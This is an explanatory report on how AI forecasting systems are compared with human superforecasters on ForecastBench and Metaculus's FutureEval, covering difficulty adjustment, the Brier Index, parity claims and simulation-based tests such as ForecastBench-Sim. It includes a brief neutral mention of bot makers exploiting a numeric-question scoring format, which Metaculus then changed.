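Counting missing forecasts as 50% can also mislead. Murphy tested whether a forecasting agent did better when it kept a running summary of its evidence. With the model Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted forecasts on 6.2% of market questions without the summary and 82.4% with it. Failed runs without a summary counted as 50%, so the summary seemed to improve the forecasts greatly. But much of the gain may have come from submitting more forecasts, so Murphy left these results out.

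### How easier questions distort a ranking

The table below shows made-up Brier scores on four questions. Superforecasters answered the 2024 questions, a newer model answered the 2026 questions, and an older model answered all four.

| | Question 1 (2024) | Question 2 (2024) | Question 3 (2026) | Question 4 (2026) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.16 |
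| Older model | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Newer model | – | – | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Because the 2026 questions were easier, the plain averages make the newer model look more than three times as accurate as the superforecasters. They also make the older model look better than the superforecasters, although it lost to them on both questions they shared.

Something similar happens in Murphy's real data. On market questions, Foresight-32B had a higher Brier Index than Grok 4.20 (81.0 to 79.5), but Foresight answered only a November 2025 set and Grok only an October one. Murphy's own agent answered both sets and scored 86.7 in November and 81.3 in October. Grok was about 2 points behind the agent on the same questions, while Foresight was nearly 6 points behind.

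Forecasting researchers knew this problem from tournaments in which people choose their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average Brier score can make them look more or less expert depending on which events they pick. Its remedy comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

### The difficulty adjustment

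FRI's adjustment for dataset questions follows the same idea. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits each score into a part for the forecaster, a part for the question and an unexplained remainder:

*b*ᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is forecaster *i*'s Brier score on question *j*, αᵢ is how badly the forecaster tends to do, and γⱼ is how hard the question is. A computer finds the values of α and γ that leave the smallest squared remainders. As Murphy restates the formula from FRI's technical report, the adjusted score on each question is then

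adjusted score = *b*ᵢⱼ − γⱼ + mean γ.

Subtracting γⱼ removes the question's difficulty. Adding the mean difficulty of all the questions puts the result back on the original scale, so someone who says 50% to every question still gets 0.25.

The invented table is easy to solve by hand because the gaps between forecasters are constant. The older model answered everything, so its α can be set to zero, which makes its own scores the difficulties: 0.16, 0.24, 0.06 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.14. (Any other value would shift all the difficulties equally and cancel out.)

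| | Average score minus difficulty | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Newer model | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Older model | 0 | 0.14 |

The superforecasters now come first. They beat the older model by 0.04 and the newer model beat it by only 0.03.

A simpler correction subtracts each question's average score across the forecasters who answered it, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does in its comparison of forecasting systems. In the invented table, this would put the superforecasters at −0.020 and the newer model at −0.015, which halves the gap. The superforecasters' good scores make the 2024 questions look easier than they were, which worsens their own adjusted scores. A fixed-effects model avoids this by accounting for who answered each question.

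For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, FRI measures difficulty by the market's own error. If *m* is the market price on the due date and *o* is the outcome,

γⱼ = (*mⱼ* − *oⱼ*)².

Suppose the market price is 0.7 and the event happens, so the question's difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market. Dominus applied this method to the superforecasters' real score. They averaged 0.0830 on the 57 resolved questions, 0.0173 better than the market's 0.1003. Subtracting that lead from the mean difficulty of 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596, or 75.6 on the Brier Index. Their unadjusted score would have been 71.2, so adjusting for their harder questions raises it by more than four points.

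The adjustment doesn't change the differences in score between forecasters who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amounts from all of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) checked this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. Within each round, ranking models by their lead over the market gave the same order as ranking them by raw Brier score. Measuring scores against the market price therefore doesn't stop a model from doing well by copying that price.

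FRI tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence for making some adjustment, though a simulation can't show whether real forecasters behave like the simulated ones.

One drawback is that published scores change even when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' market score on the Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their lead over the market stayed about the same. By August the pool included harder questions, and the mean difficulty that FRI adds back had risen by 37%.

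Ratios between adjusted scores are unstable for the same reason. In April, Good Judgment compared market scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% higher. With August's mean difficulty, the same two performances would score about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's score about a third higher.

### Linking 2026 models to 2024 forecasters

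In the invented table, the superforecasters and the newer model can be compared only through the older model. The same was true of GPT-4.5, which came out seven months after the human survey. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it answered none of the questions the superforecasters did, so its position relative to them is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

This works only if the gap between two forecasters on questions they both answered would be the same on other questions. If superforecasters beat an older model by 0.04 in 2024, they would also have to beat it by 0.04 on the 2026 questions, which they never saw.

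This could fail as models age. An older model's information about current events is increasingly out of date, so its scores get worse even if the questions are no harder. The fixed-effects model can count this as rising difficulty and overrate newer models. Suppose age alone added 0.02 to the older model's 2026 scores in the table. Without that, its scores would have been 0.04 and 0.08, so the newer model's real lead over it is 0.01 instead of 0.03. The superforecasters would then be 0.03 ahead of the newer model, three times the estimated gap.

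According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But models from the July 2024 round would all have dropped out by July 2025, so comparing them with a system that enters in May 2026 probably requires going through at least two other models in turn. Each step adds error, which is one reason to take seriously FRI's warning that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

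The gap may also depend on the kind of question. By mid-2026, the superforecasters' dataset scores covered forecasts up to a year ahead, while a new system's covered only a few weeks. If people are relatively better at long-range forecasts, or models at short-range ones, the adjustment will give the wrong difference between them. Keeping the same question templates helps by at least keeping the subjects similar.

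Market questions don't need the chain of models, because the market price serves as a common benchmark. But this requires prices to be about as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If they have become more accurate, perhaps because traders now use AI, beating them by the same margin takes more skill than it used to, and the adjustment underrates newer systems. A change in the mix of platforms could also affect the comparison.

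Subtracting the market's whole error assumes that other forecasters' errors rise as fast as the market's. Dominus tested this and found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two-thirds of a unit. A forecaster with harder questions can therefore get too much credit. To estimate the effect on the superforecasters, Dominus compared how close prices were to 0% or 100% on their questions and in the rest of the pool. Correcting for the difference raised their lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This problem therefore seems small here, though the price is a crude guide to how hard a question is.

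Murphy avoids most of these assumptions by comparing systems only on questions they both answered. Nobody can compare superforecasters with current models this way until the superforecasters answer a new round of questions.

### The 50-day wait

FRI chose 50 days because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. For example, GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts would have resolved, along with any market questions that finished early.

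Market rankings are still quite noisy after 50 days. Dominus reports from FRI's analysis that their stability at that point was about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 presumably means no change, and that about 70% of the top quarter stayed in that quarter.

The preliminary leaderboard usually lists a system after about ten days. It covers only dataset questions, and at that stage the results are almost entirely one-week forecasts, many of them correlated. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April. It calls this "noise in a small sample", while the Forecasting Research Institute says its analysis shows the early results are robust. The reversal may be weaker evidence against the early results than it seems, because four models from one company probably make similar mistakes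 and could easily fall together, but it is still a good reason to wait for the full leaderboard.

### From Brier score to Brier Index

In March 2026, FRI changed the leaderboard's main figure from the adjusted Brier score to the Brier Index because Kučinskas and colleagues wanted a number that was easier to explain. At the time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103. It is hard to tell from these figures whether either score is good or whether the gap is large, partly because Brier scores are in squared units.

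Taking the square root of 0.086 brings the score back to ordinary probability units, giving about 0.293. Subtracting this from 1 makes higher scores better, and multiplying by 100 gives 70.7%. Kučinskas and colleagues report 70.6%, presumably because they started from an unrounded score. The best AI systems get 67.9%, which is 2.7 points lower. By comparison, the best model's score had risen by 2.4 points in a year.

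An index of 70.6% is the score a forecaster would get by giving a 70.6% probability to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. It is not the share of questions the forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time but have an index of only 51%.

The square root of a Brier score can be larger than the forecaster's average miss, but never smaller, because squaring gives large misses extra weight. A forecaster who misses by 0 on one question and by 0.4 on another has an average miss of 0.2, but the square root of their Brier score is about 0.28.

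FRI averages the market and dataset Brier scores before converting the result to the index. In April 2026, superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on market questions and 63.9 on dataset questions, which average 72.1, but their overall index was 70.9. The order of these steps can change who ranks higher. A forecaster with Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.25 would have indices of 90 and 50, which average 70, while a forecaster with 0.12 on both would have an index of 65.4. Averaging the indices would put the first forecaster ahead, but FRI's method puts the second ahead because 0.12 is better than the first forecaster's average Brier score of 0.13.

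Other researchers have started using the index, for example in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026). The paper also warns that a forecaster can score well by separating likely events from unlikely ones while still being overconfident. Anyone who plans to weigh a probability against costs needs to check the forecaster's calibration separately.

### A mistaken claim about honesty

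Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed that the index was strictly proper, rewarding honest forecasts as the Brier score does. They reasoned that the index always ranks forecasts in the same order as the Brier score. A reader commented that this doesn't follow, because with a single question the index becomes 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), which depends on the absolute error.

The reader was right, because absolute error rewards exaggeration. The Forecasting Research Institute thanked the reader for spotting a "technical error", removed the claim, and published an addendum on 5 March 2026 crediting Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti.

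According to the addendum, the mistake has little practical effect because luck mostly averages out over many independent questions, leaving a forecaster's Brier score close to its expected value. The forecast with the best expected Brier score then also has very nearly the best expected index. If every event has a 70% chance, the forecast with the best expected index falls from 100% with one question to about 72% with ten independent ones. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, which is probably enough to make exaggeration hardly worthwhile, even though many of the questions are related.

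The correction didn't change the ranking either. FRI takes the square root only after averaging the Brier scores, so a lower average always means a higher index. If FRI had calculated an index for each question and averaged those, it would have ranked forecasters by absolute error, and some of their ranks would have changed.

### Why the parity date moved

Switching from Brier scores to the Brier Index moved FRI's projection of when the best models would match superforecasters from March 2027 to May 2027. Both projections extend a straight line through the same results from the best models until it reaches the superforecasters' score.

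This happens because the same improvement in Brier score adds more points to the index as scores approach zero. Going from 0.11 to 0.10 adds about 1.5 points, while going from 0.03 to 0.02 adds about 3.2. Steady progress in Brier scores therefore looks like accelerating progress on the index. A straight-line projection on the index leaves out this acceleration, so it reaches a given score later than a straight-line projection of Brier scores.

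Suppose the best model's Brier score falls from 0.13 to 0.11 in a year and the target is 0.086. At that rate, the model will reach the target in another 1.2 years (0.024 ÷ 0.02). On the index, the same model rises from 63.9 to 66.8 and the target is 70.7. At 2.9 points a year, reaching it will take about 1.33 years, between one and two months longer than the Brier score estimate.

Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that progress is more linear on one scale than on the other, so neither projected date is better supported. The two-month shift is also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval ran from February 2026 to January 2028 for the Brier score and from April 2026 to May 2028 for the index. Even these wide intervals assume that progress stays linear. FRI announced likely parity in July 2026, which is within both intervals but eight months before one projected date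 and ten months before the other.

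## Judging whether models have matched the best human forecasters

Two contests provide most of the evidence on whether AI systems have caught up with skilled human forecasters. ForecastBench compares current systems with superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions at nearly the same time. People were clearly ahead in both contests in mid-2025, but a year later the gaps were too small to measure.

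### ForecastBench scores from 2024 to early 2026

| | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap | Kind of Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 | Raw, on the same 200 questions |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 | Adjusted for difficulty |
| Early 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Grok 4.20 Preview and Cassi) | 0.017 | Adjusted for difficulty |

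The superforecasters made no new forecasts, but their score changed as more of their questions resolved and FRI began adjusting for question difficulty. The gap between their score and the models' is therefore more informative than either score alone, although the 2024 gap isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

The general public scored 0.121 in 2024, about the same as the best model. By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. It fell that far partly because FRI tests so many models, but the best models were well ahead of the public by then.

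Bastani and colleagues called the remaining gap between models and superforecasters modest. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted score of 0.131. Two years later, GPT-4.5 had improved on that by 0.030 and was 0.020 short of superforecasters. They also measured progress from 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from 0.25 to a perfect score, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. Both were closer to the best achievable score than these percentages suggest, because some events are unpredictable.

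A few months after FRI let outside teams enter, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI's Grok 4.20 Preview and a system from Cassi were tied for second place, ahead of FRI's own runs of GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the gap to superforecasters had shrunk by only 0.003 in the eight months between GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and the Grok preview, which dates from that October. At FRI's estimated rate of 0.016 a year, the gap should have shrunk by about 0.011, so progress seemed to be slowing.

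### The July 2026 report

In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions, on dataset questions and overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. Dominus dates the first AI lead on market questions to 29 June. The leading system was a Cassi entry with the date 10 May in its name. FRI makes new entries wait 50 days before they appear, and 29 June was 50 days after 10 May. The system therefore took the lead on the first day it could appear, and it may have been that good since May.

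In April, the best AI system trailed superforecasters by about 0.020 Brier points on market questions. On 11 August, Cassi led them by about 0.005 points, scoring 76.6 on the Brier Index to their 75.6.

FRI's parity report, published between those dates, in July, described four entries as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall: one from Cassi, two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind. It did not report that any had passed them. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. Until shortly before, only one submission had ranked above them. Four entries from one company had also led on that leaderboard in the spring, and their early leads faded, but a lead held by 17 entries is harder to dismiss.

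### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

FRI ran a significance test on each system, starting from the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The test was one-sided, so it presumably counted only gaps in the superforecasters' favour. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the *p*-value is below 0.05.

| System | *p*-value |
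|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

If Cassi's system were as good as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time, so the result is no reason to think that the superforecasters are better. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure is about 14%. That is weak evidence that superforecasters are still ahead of them, and calling all four "indistinguishable" hides this difference. In the 2024 comparison, the figure for the superforecasters' lead over the best model was below 0.1%.

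A large *p*-value can mean that the gap is tiny or that the test is too noisy to detect a gap that matters. For example, a novice could be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster on a test of only three questions. None of these *p*-values is the probability that the two sides are equal.

Based on Dominus's August figures for market questions, Cassi's lead over the market price has a 95% interval of about 0.006 to 0.040, and the superforecasters' lead has one of about 0.002 to 0.035. Treating the two as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the difference between them, from Cassi being 0.020 worse to Cassi being 0.029 better. The data are therefore consistent with a real AI lead, a tie, or, just barely, a human lead about as large as the one in April that had supposedly disappeared. Much of this uncertainty comes from the superforecasters' results, which cover only 57 resolved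 market questions.

To show that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, researchers first have to choose a gap in scores that is too small to matter, such as 0.005. They then need enough data for the whole interval around the measured gap to fall within 0.005 of zero. FRI's July post doesn't set such a margin, but it notes that the intervals overlap substantially and concludes that the results are "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". That wording is fair, as is the "likely" in the post's title, but headlines tend to drop such qualifications.

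Now that several companies are near parity with the superforecasters, one lucky AI entry is a less likely explanation. But the superforecasters may have done worse than usual in July 2024 by chance, which would make every AI system look better by comparison. Researchers would need new human forecasts to detect this, because adding more AI systems wouldn't reveal it.

### Projections and expectations

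FRI's October 2025 post opened with a disagreement from a podcast about how long AI would take to match top human forecasters. The election forecaster Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues extended straight-line trends in the best models' scores to see whose prediction was closer.

| Questions | Projected date of parity | 95% interval | What happened |
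|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | FRI dates the match to May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | Cassi took the lead on 29 June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | FRI reported likely parity in July 2026 |

The overall date is later than both of the others, even though the overall score is the average of the other two scores. This is probably because each line is based on a different set of models. The leader was o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, and the best model on one kind of question isn't necessarily the best on average.

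All three projections were within four months of what happened, which is impressive for such a simple method. Some of that was luck, because the interval for market questions was almost four years wide and its trend line was fitted to models that were partly copying market prices. FRI's next update made the overall projection worse, as Kučinskas and colleagues put the date in 2027 after slow progress in late 2025. They warned that the trend lines were based on few models, so one disappointing or excellent entry can move the date by months.

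The overall comparison is also slightly unfair to the projection. The projected date is when the best AI score would equal the superforecasters' score, but FRI could make its announcement once the gap was too small to detect, which normally happens earlier.

People's forecasts were less accurate than the straight-line extrapolation. In February 2026, FRI published a round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI likely reached parity with superforecasters five months after the round was published. Beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so these forecasts aren't strictly wrong yet, but all three now look too slow.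 Superforecasters came closest, although they had underestimated AI progress on other questions.

FRI had described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment objected that many of them expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works, and thought such a win would mean little. They pointed to its many questions about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. If they were right, AI should have pulled ahead on dataset questions long before it caught up on market questions. The gap was less than two months, though some market questions also depend heavily on data, which weakens the comparison.

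Another superforecaster in the survey predicted that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". Bastani and colleagues had also thought the final improvements might be the hardest, but ForecastBench results so far show little sign of this.

### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

FutureEval's professional forecasters (Pros) and its team of top bots answer the same questions in the same week, so the comparison doesn't need a difficulty adjustment or a chain of older models. Metaculus also scores the teams differently. If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

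100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

If the bots said 60% and the Pros said 65%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.65), or about −8. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

This logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. If the Pros gave an event a 2% chance, the bots gave it 1%, and it happened, the bots would lose 69 points, which is huge for this contest, but their Brier score would be only 0.02 worse than the Pros'. FutureEval is therefore a better test of whether forecasters can tell unlikely events from very unlikely ones.

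| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1, estimated from the *p*-value |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what actually happened. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. Metaculus reported a *p*-value of 0.00001 for the second quarter of 2025, so the Pros' lead that season was very unlikely to be due to chance. The bots' improvement since then is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the intervals for that season and spring 2026 don't overlap.

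The change was also sudden. The first four seasons showed no clear trend, and Metaculus says in *FutureEval spring results* that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. Better models are the most likely explanation for the change. In Metaculus's survey of outside bot makers, the ten with the highest scores all used GPT-5.2 or a newer model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

For the summer, Wilson gives a *p*-value of 0.935 from a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The spring result, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.247, is still better evidence that the teams are close, because it makes a deficit of more than about five points unlikely. The summer *p*-value implies that the summer result is nearly twice as uncertain, so the bots could still have been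 more than six points behind. Luck could easily explain the change between the two seasons (*p* = 0.784).

In the spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, which would happen only about one time in a hundred if each question were a coin toss. The average scores were nearly level because the bots won by larger margins when they won. So the Pros may still have been a little better on a typical question, while the bots avoided some large errors. Someone who needs protection from rare surprises might prefer the bots.

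The bots also scored higher on questions asking for a number (3.47) than on yes/no questions (−2.51) or multiple-choice questions (−5.02), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. Bots have an advantage on numeric questions that is unrelated to foresight, because they submit their forecasts through code, while people have to shape a curve on a screen. Some bot makers had used this to put all their probability on whole numbers when only a whole number could be correct. When Metaculus noticed, it converted questions to a different format.

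The near-tie also applies only to the best bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about the same as the ten best bots in 2024.

### What agreement between the two contests adds

FutureEval and ForecastBench have different weaknesses, so their agreement carries some weight. An unlucky or outdated human baseline could explain ForecastBench's result, but not FutureEval's result at Metaculus, where ten other people made fresh forecasts. Copying market prices can't easily explain FutureEval's result either, because the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts and the Pros could also look at public markets. FutureEval's small number of questions could hide a modest human lead, but ForecastBench tests systems on far more.

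The systems were also largely different. Cassi's bot didn't make Metaculus's spring bot team. In a ranking of individuals on the shared questions, it came 14th, only slightly behind the lowest of the ten Pros. That season ended in April, before Cassi entered its leading system on ForecastBench, so the two results don't contradict each other. They show that a system can match the median of a group of superforecasters in one contest without clearly beating any professional in another.

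The agreement has limits because most of these systems depend on language models from the same few companies, and those models may make the same mistakes. Nearly all the evidence on current systems also comes from short-term questions, so superforecasters could still be much better at forecasting five years ahead.

In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that human forecasters were still ahead of models, writing that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That matches the results of most of the earlier seasons but not the one that ended in April, though Metaculus may not have published that result by then.

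AI systems also rank near the top of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest in which bots compete with the platform's ordinary users. On 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was first, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, had changed his mind by then.

Percentile ranks in the Cup can be misleading because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a plain Metaculus bot that came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, or in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was still 33rd, which is below the middle.

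One small test favours the superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%.

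They were right, but this is weak evidence because the US central bank normally makes only eight such decisions a year and the AI made its forecasts after the fact. Raising a forecast from 92% to 100% also improves its Brier score by less than 0.01 if the event happens, but makes the penalty under a logarithmic score infinite if it doesn't.

In November 2026, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance at traditional forecasting questions". There is good evidence that they equal top humans on short-term questions, but ForecastBench and FutureEval do not yet show that they do better. The claim also covers only traditional questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional "what if" questions.

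## Testing forecasts in simulated worlds

Conditional questions are hard to score because history happens only once. If a forecaster says that a new government would make a ceasefire more likely, but the old government stays in power, nobody finds out whether the forecaster was right. Lee and colleagues point to a solution that IARPA proposed in 2017. Forecasters would read reports on computer-played games of Civilization, in which rival nations expand and fight over centuries. The organisers would then rerun the games to see what else could have happened.

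ForecastBench-Sim applies this idea to language models. Lee and colleagues introduced it in June 2026. In November they published a much larger version, which no longer listed Berkeley as an affiliation.

Simulated outcomes are also available quickly, since a computer can run ten years of a simulated city in about a tenth of a second. Organisers can find plenty of rare events by running each world many times and counting what happens. Because each game is new, no model's training data can include its outcome.

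### One question and 1,000 futures

Most of the work uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. For the November version, Lee and colleagues ran eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, and stopped them at turn 60. Software then wrote a world report of about 19,000 characters on each game. The report lists each civilisation's government, treasury, cities, territory and army, with figures for every fifth turn. It also describes relations between each pair of civilisations and includes a log of events.

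One question is whether two civilisations, Ghana and the Sammarinese, will reach a ceasefire or armistice between turns 61 and 120. A model reads the report and gives a probability. The researchers replay the saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers each time, so that events can turn out differently. They estimate the true probability, *q*, as the share of replays with a ceasefire or armistice in that period.

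Suppose there is a ceasefire in 400 of the 1,000 replays, so *q* is 0.40, and the model's forecast *f* was 0.55. Its expected Brier score is 0.2625, but 0.24 of that is *q*(1 − *q*), the part that no forecaster can avoid. Subtracting it leaves the excess Brier score:

(*f* − *q*)² = (0.55 − 0.40)² = 0.0225.

This subtraction is impossible with a real-world benchmark because each question has only one outcome and *q* remains unknown. It was also impossible in the June version, because that version scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game.

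A thousand replays typically put *q* within one or two percentage points of the right value. The bigger problem is that the replays start from the whole saved game, while the model gets only the report. The November reports omit the map and what each civilisation is researching, so even an ideal reader couldn't score zero on every question.

For rare events, Lee and colleagues use a logarithmic score, because squared errors between small probabilities are tiny. They call it excess bits:

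*q* log₂(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)).

If an event has a 1% chance, a forecast of 5% costs 0.036 bits and a forecast of 20% costs 0.26.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Some questions ask for a number, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 210. The model answers with five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the number it gives the outcome a 90% chance of falling below.

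The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It works like asking "Will the answer be at most *z*?" for every possible number *z*, taking the Brier score of each forecast, and adding them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *I*(*z*))² d*z*

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the answer is at most *z*, and *I*(*z*) is 1 if the answer turns out to be at most *z* and 0 if not. A lower CRPS is better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the answer.

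When forecasters give only five percentiles, researchers can approximate the CRPS by penalising each one separately. The penalty on a 90th percentile is 90 if the outcome is 100 above it, but only 10 if the outcome is 100 below. Forecasters therefore do best by naming a number that they expect one outcome in ten to exceed. The penalty has no upper limit, so a wildly high estimate can still be penalised heavily.

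Excess CRPS is a forecast's CRPS minus the score that the replays' own percentiles would get. Lee and colleagues divide it by a fixed scale for each kind of quantity so they can average scores across questions about cities and questions about technologies.

### Conditional and interventional questions

The researchers can also use the replays to answer conditional questions. After a model gives its ceasefire forecast, they tell it that another civilisation, the Rhenish, had at least four more cities at turn 90 than at turn 60, and ask for a new forecast. To find the right answer, they keep only the replays in which that happened. If the Rhenish grew that much in 250 replays and there was a ceasefire in 75 of those, the new probability is 30%.

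The fact doesn't have to cause anything. Rhenish growth might make a ceasefire less likely, or it might be a sign of a war that was going to continue anyway. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone changed the world. In small trials for the June paper, Lee and colleagues edited saved games to turn a civilisation into a republic or give it 500 gold, then ran the altered games forward.

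The November version tests interventions in Starsim, which simulates a disease spreading through 5,000 people. In one world, 431 people had caught it by day 20. Without a vaccine, the median replay had 1,669 new infections by day 40. Vaccinating a quarter of the population on day 21 cut that to 863, vaccinating half to 388, and vaccinating 90% to 55.

Models read a report on the first 20 days of a simulated epidemic and one sentence about the planned vaccination campaign, then forecast new infections. The scores don't isolate how well models understand vaccines, because a model that misjudges the epidemic itself will also do badly.

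### How 24 models did

The third simulator in the November version is Micropolis, an open-source release of the original SimCity. Fifteen cities run without a mayor, and the questions cover population, pollution and disasters, including monster attacks.

The table shows how each set of scores correlates with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general ability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both, and 0 would mean no relation.

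| Simulator and questions | Correlation with ECI | Simple baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, ordinary yes/no | 0.80 | Typical rate | 17 of 24 |
| Micropolis, rare events | 0.75 | Typical rate | 16 of 24 |
| Micropolis, numbers | 0.82 | Typical change | 11 of 24 |
| Freeciv, ordinary yes/no | 0.18 | Typical rate | None |
| Freeciv, rare events | 0.34 | Typical rate | 9 of 24 |
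| Freeciv, numbers | 0.59 | Typical change | None |
| Freeciv, conditional | 0.38 | Typical rate, ignoring the revealed fact | None |
| Starsim, no vaccine | 0.75 | Typical change | 19 of 24 |
| Starsim, with vaccine | 0.67 | Typical change, ignoring the vaccine | 23 of 23 |

The typical rate is how often the same kind of event happened in the simulator's other worlds. For numerical questions, the typical change method adds the changes seen in those worlds to the current value.

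Lee and colleagues combined all nine sets into one score, which had a correlation of 0.86 with ECI (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). More capable models clearly did better overall, but the rank of any one model is much less certain, since changing the prompt could move a model by up to 13 places.

The models did badly in Freeciv. On ordinary yes/no questions, the best excess Brier score was 0.103, worse than the 0.074 for the typical rate and the 0.075 for always saying 50%. The organisers had chosen questions evenly across the probability range, which favours the 50% answer. The typical rate also had an advantage, because it came from replays of the other seven games, which the models hadn't seen. But the models' forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19), and they averaged 31% when the true average was 50%.

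On number questions, the best model's excess score was nearly six times that of simply forecasting the typical change. Few cities had changed hands by turn 60 and few civilisations had built wonders, so the reports contained little evidence of how fast things would change later. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. In a small check, a higher setting improved five of seven models, but all seven still did worse than always forecasting 50%.

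The epidemics are a fairer test because the reports contain enough information for a good forecast. In the world with 431 cases, 327 people are infectious on day 20. Each has about six contacts a day and a 3% chance of infecting each one, and 4,569 of the 5,000 people haven't had the disease. That gives 6 × 0.03 × 327 × 4,569/5,000 ≈ 54 new infections a day at first, and about 33 recoveries. Running these equations forward gives a forecast within 2–12% of the true median for every question without a vaccine. Only seven models beat this method, even though it gives a single number without a range.

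Lee and colleagues also asked which of two regions would have more cases, but left these questions out of the overall score because they were too easy. The region that already had more cases always kept its lead, unless 90% of its people got the vaccine, in which case it always lost it.

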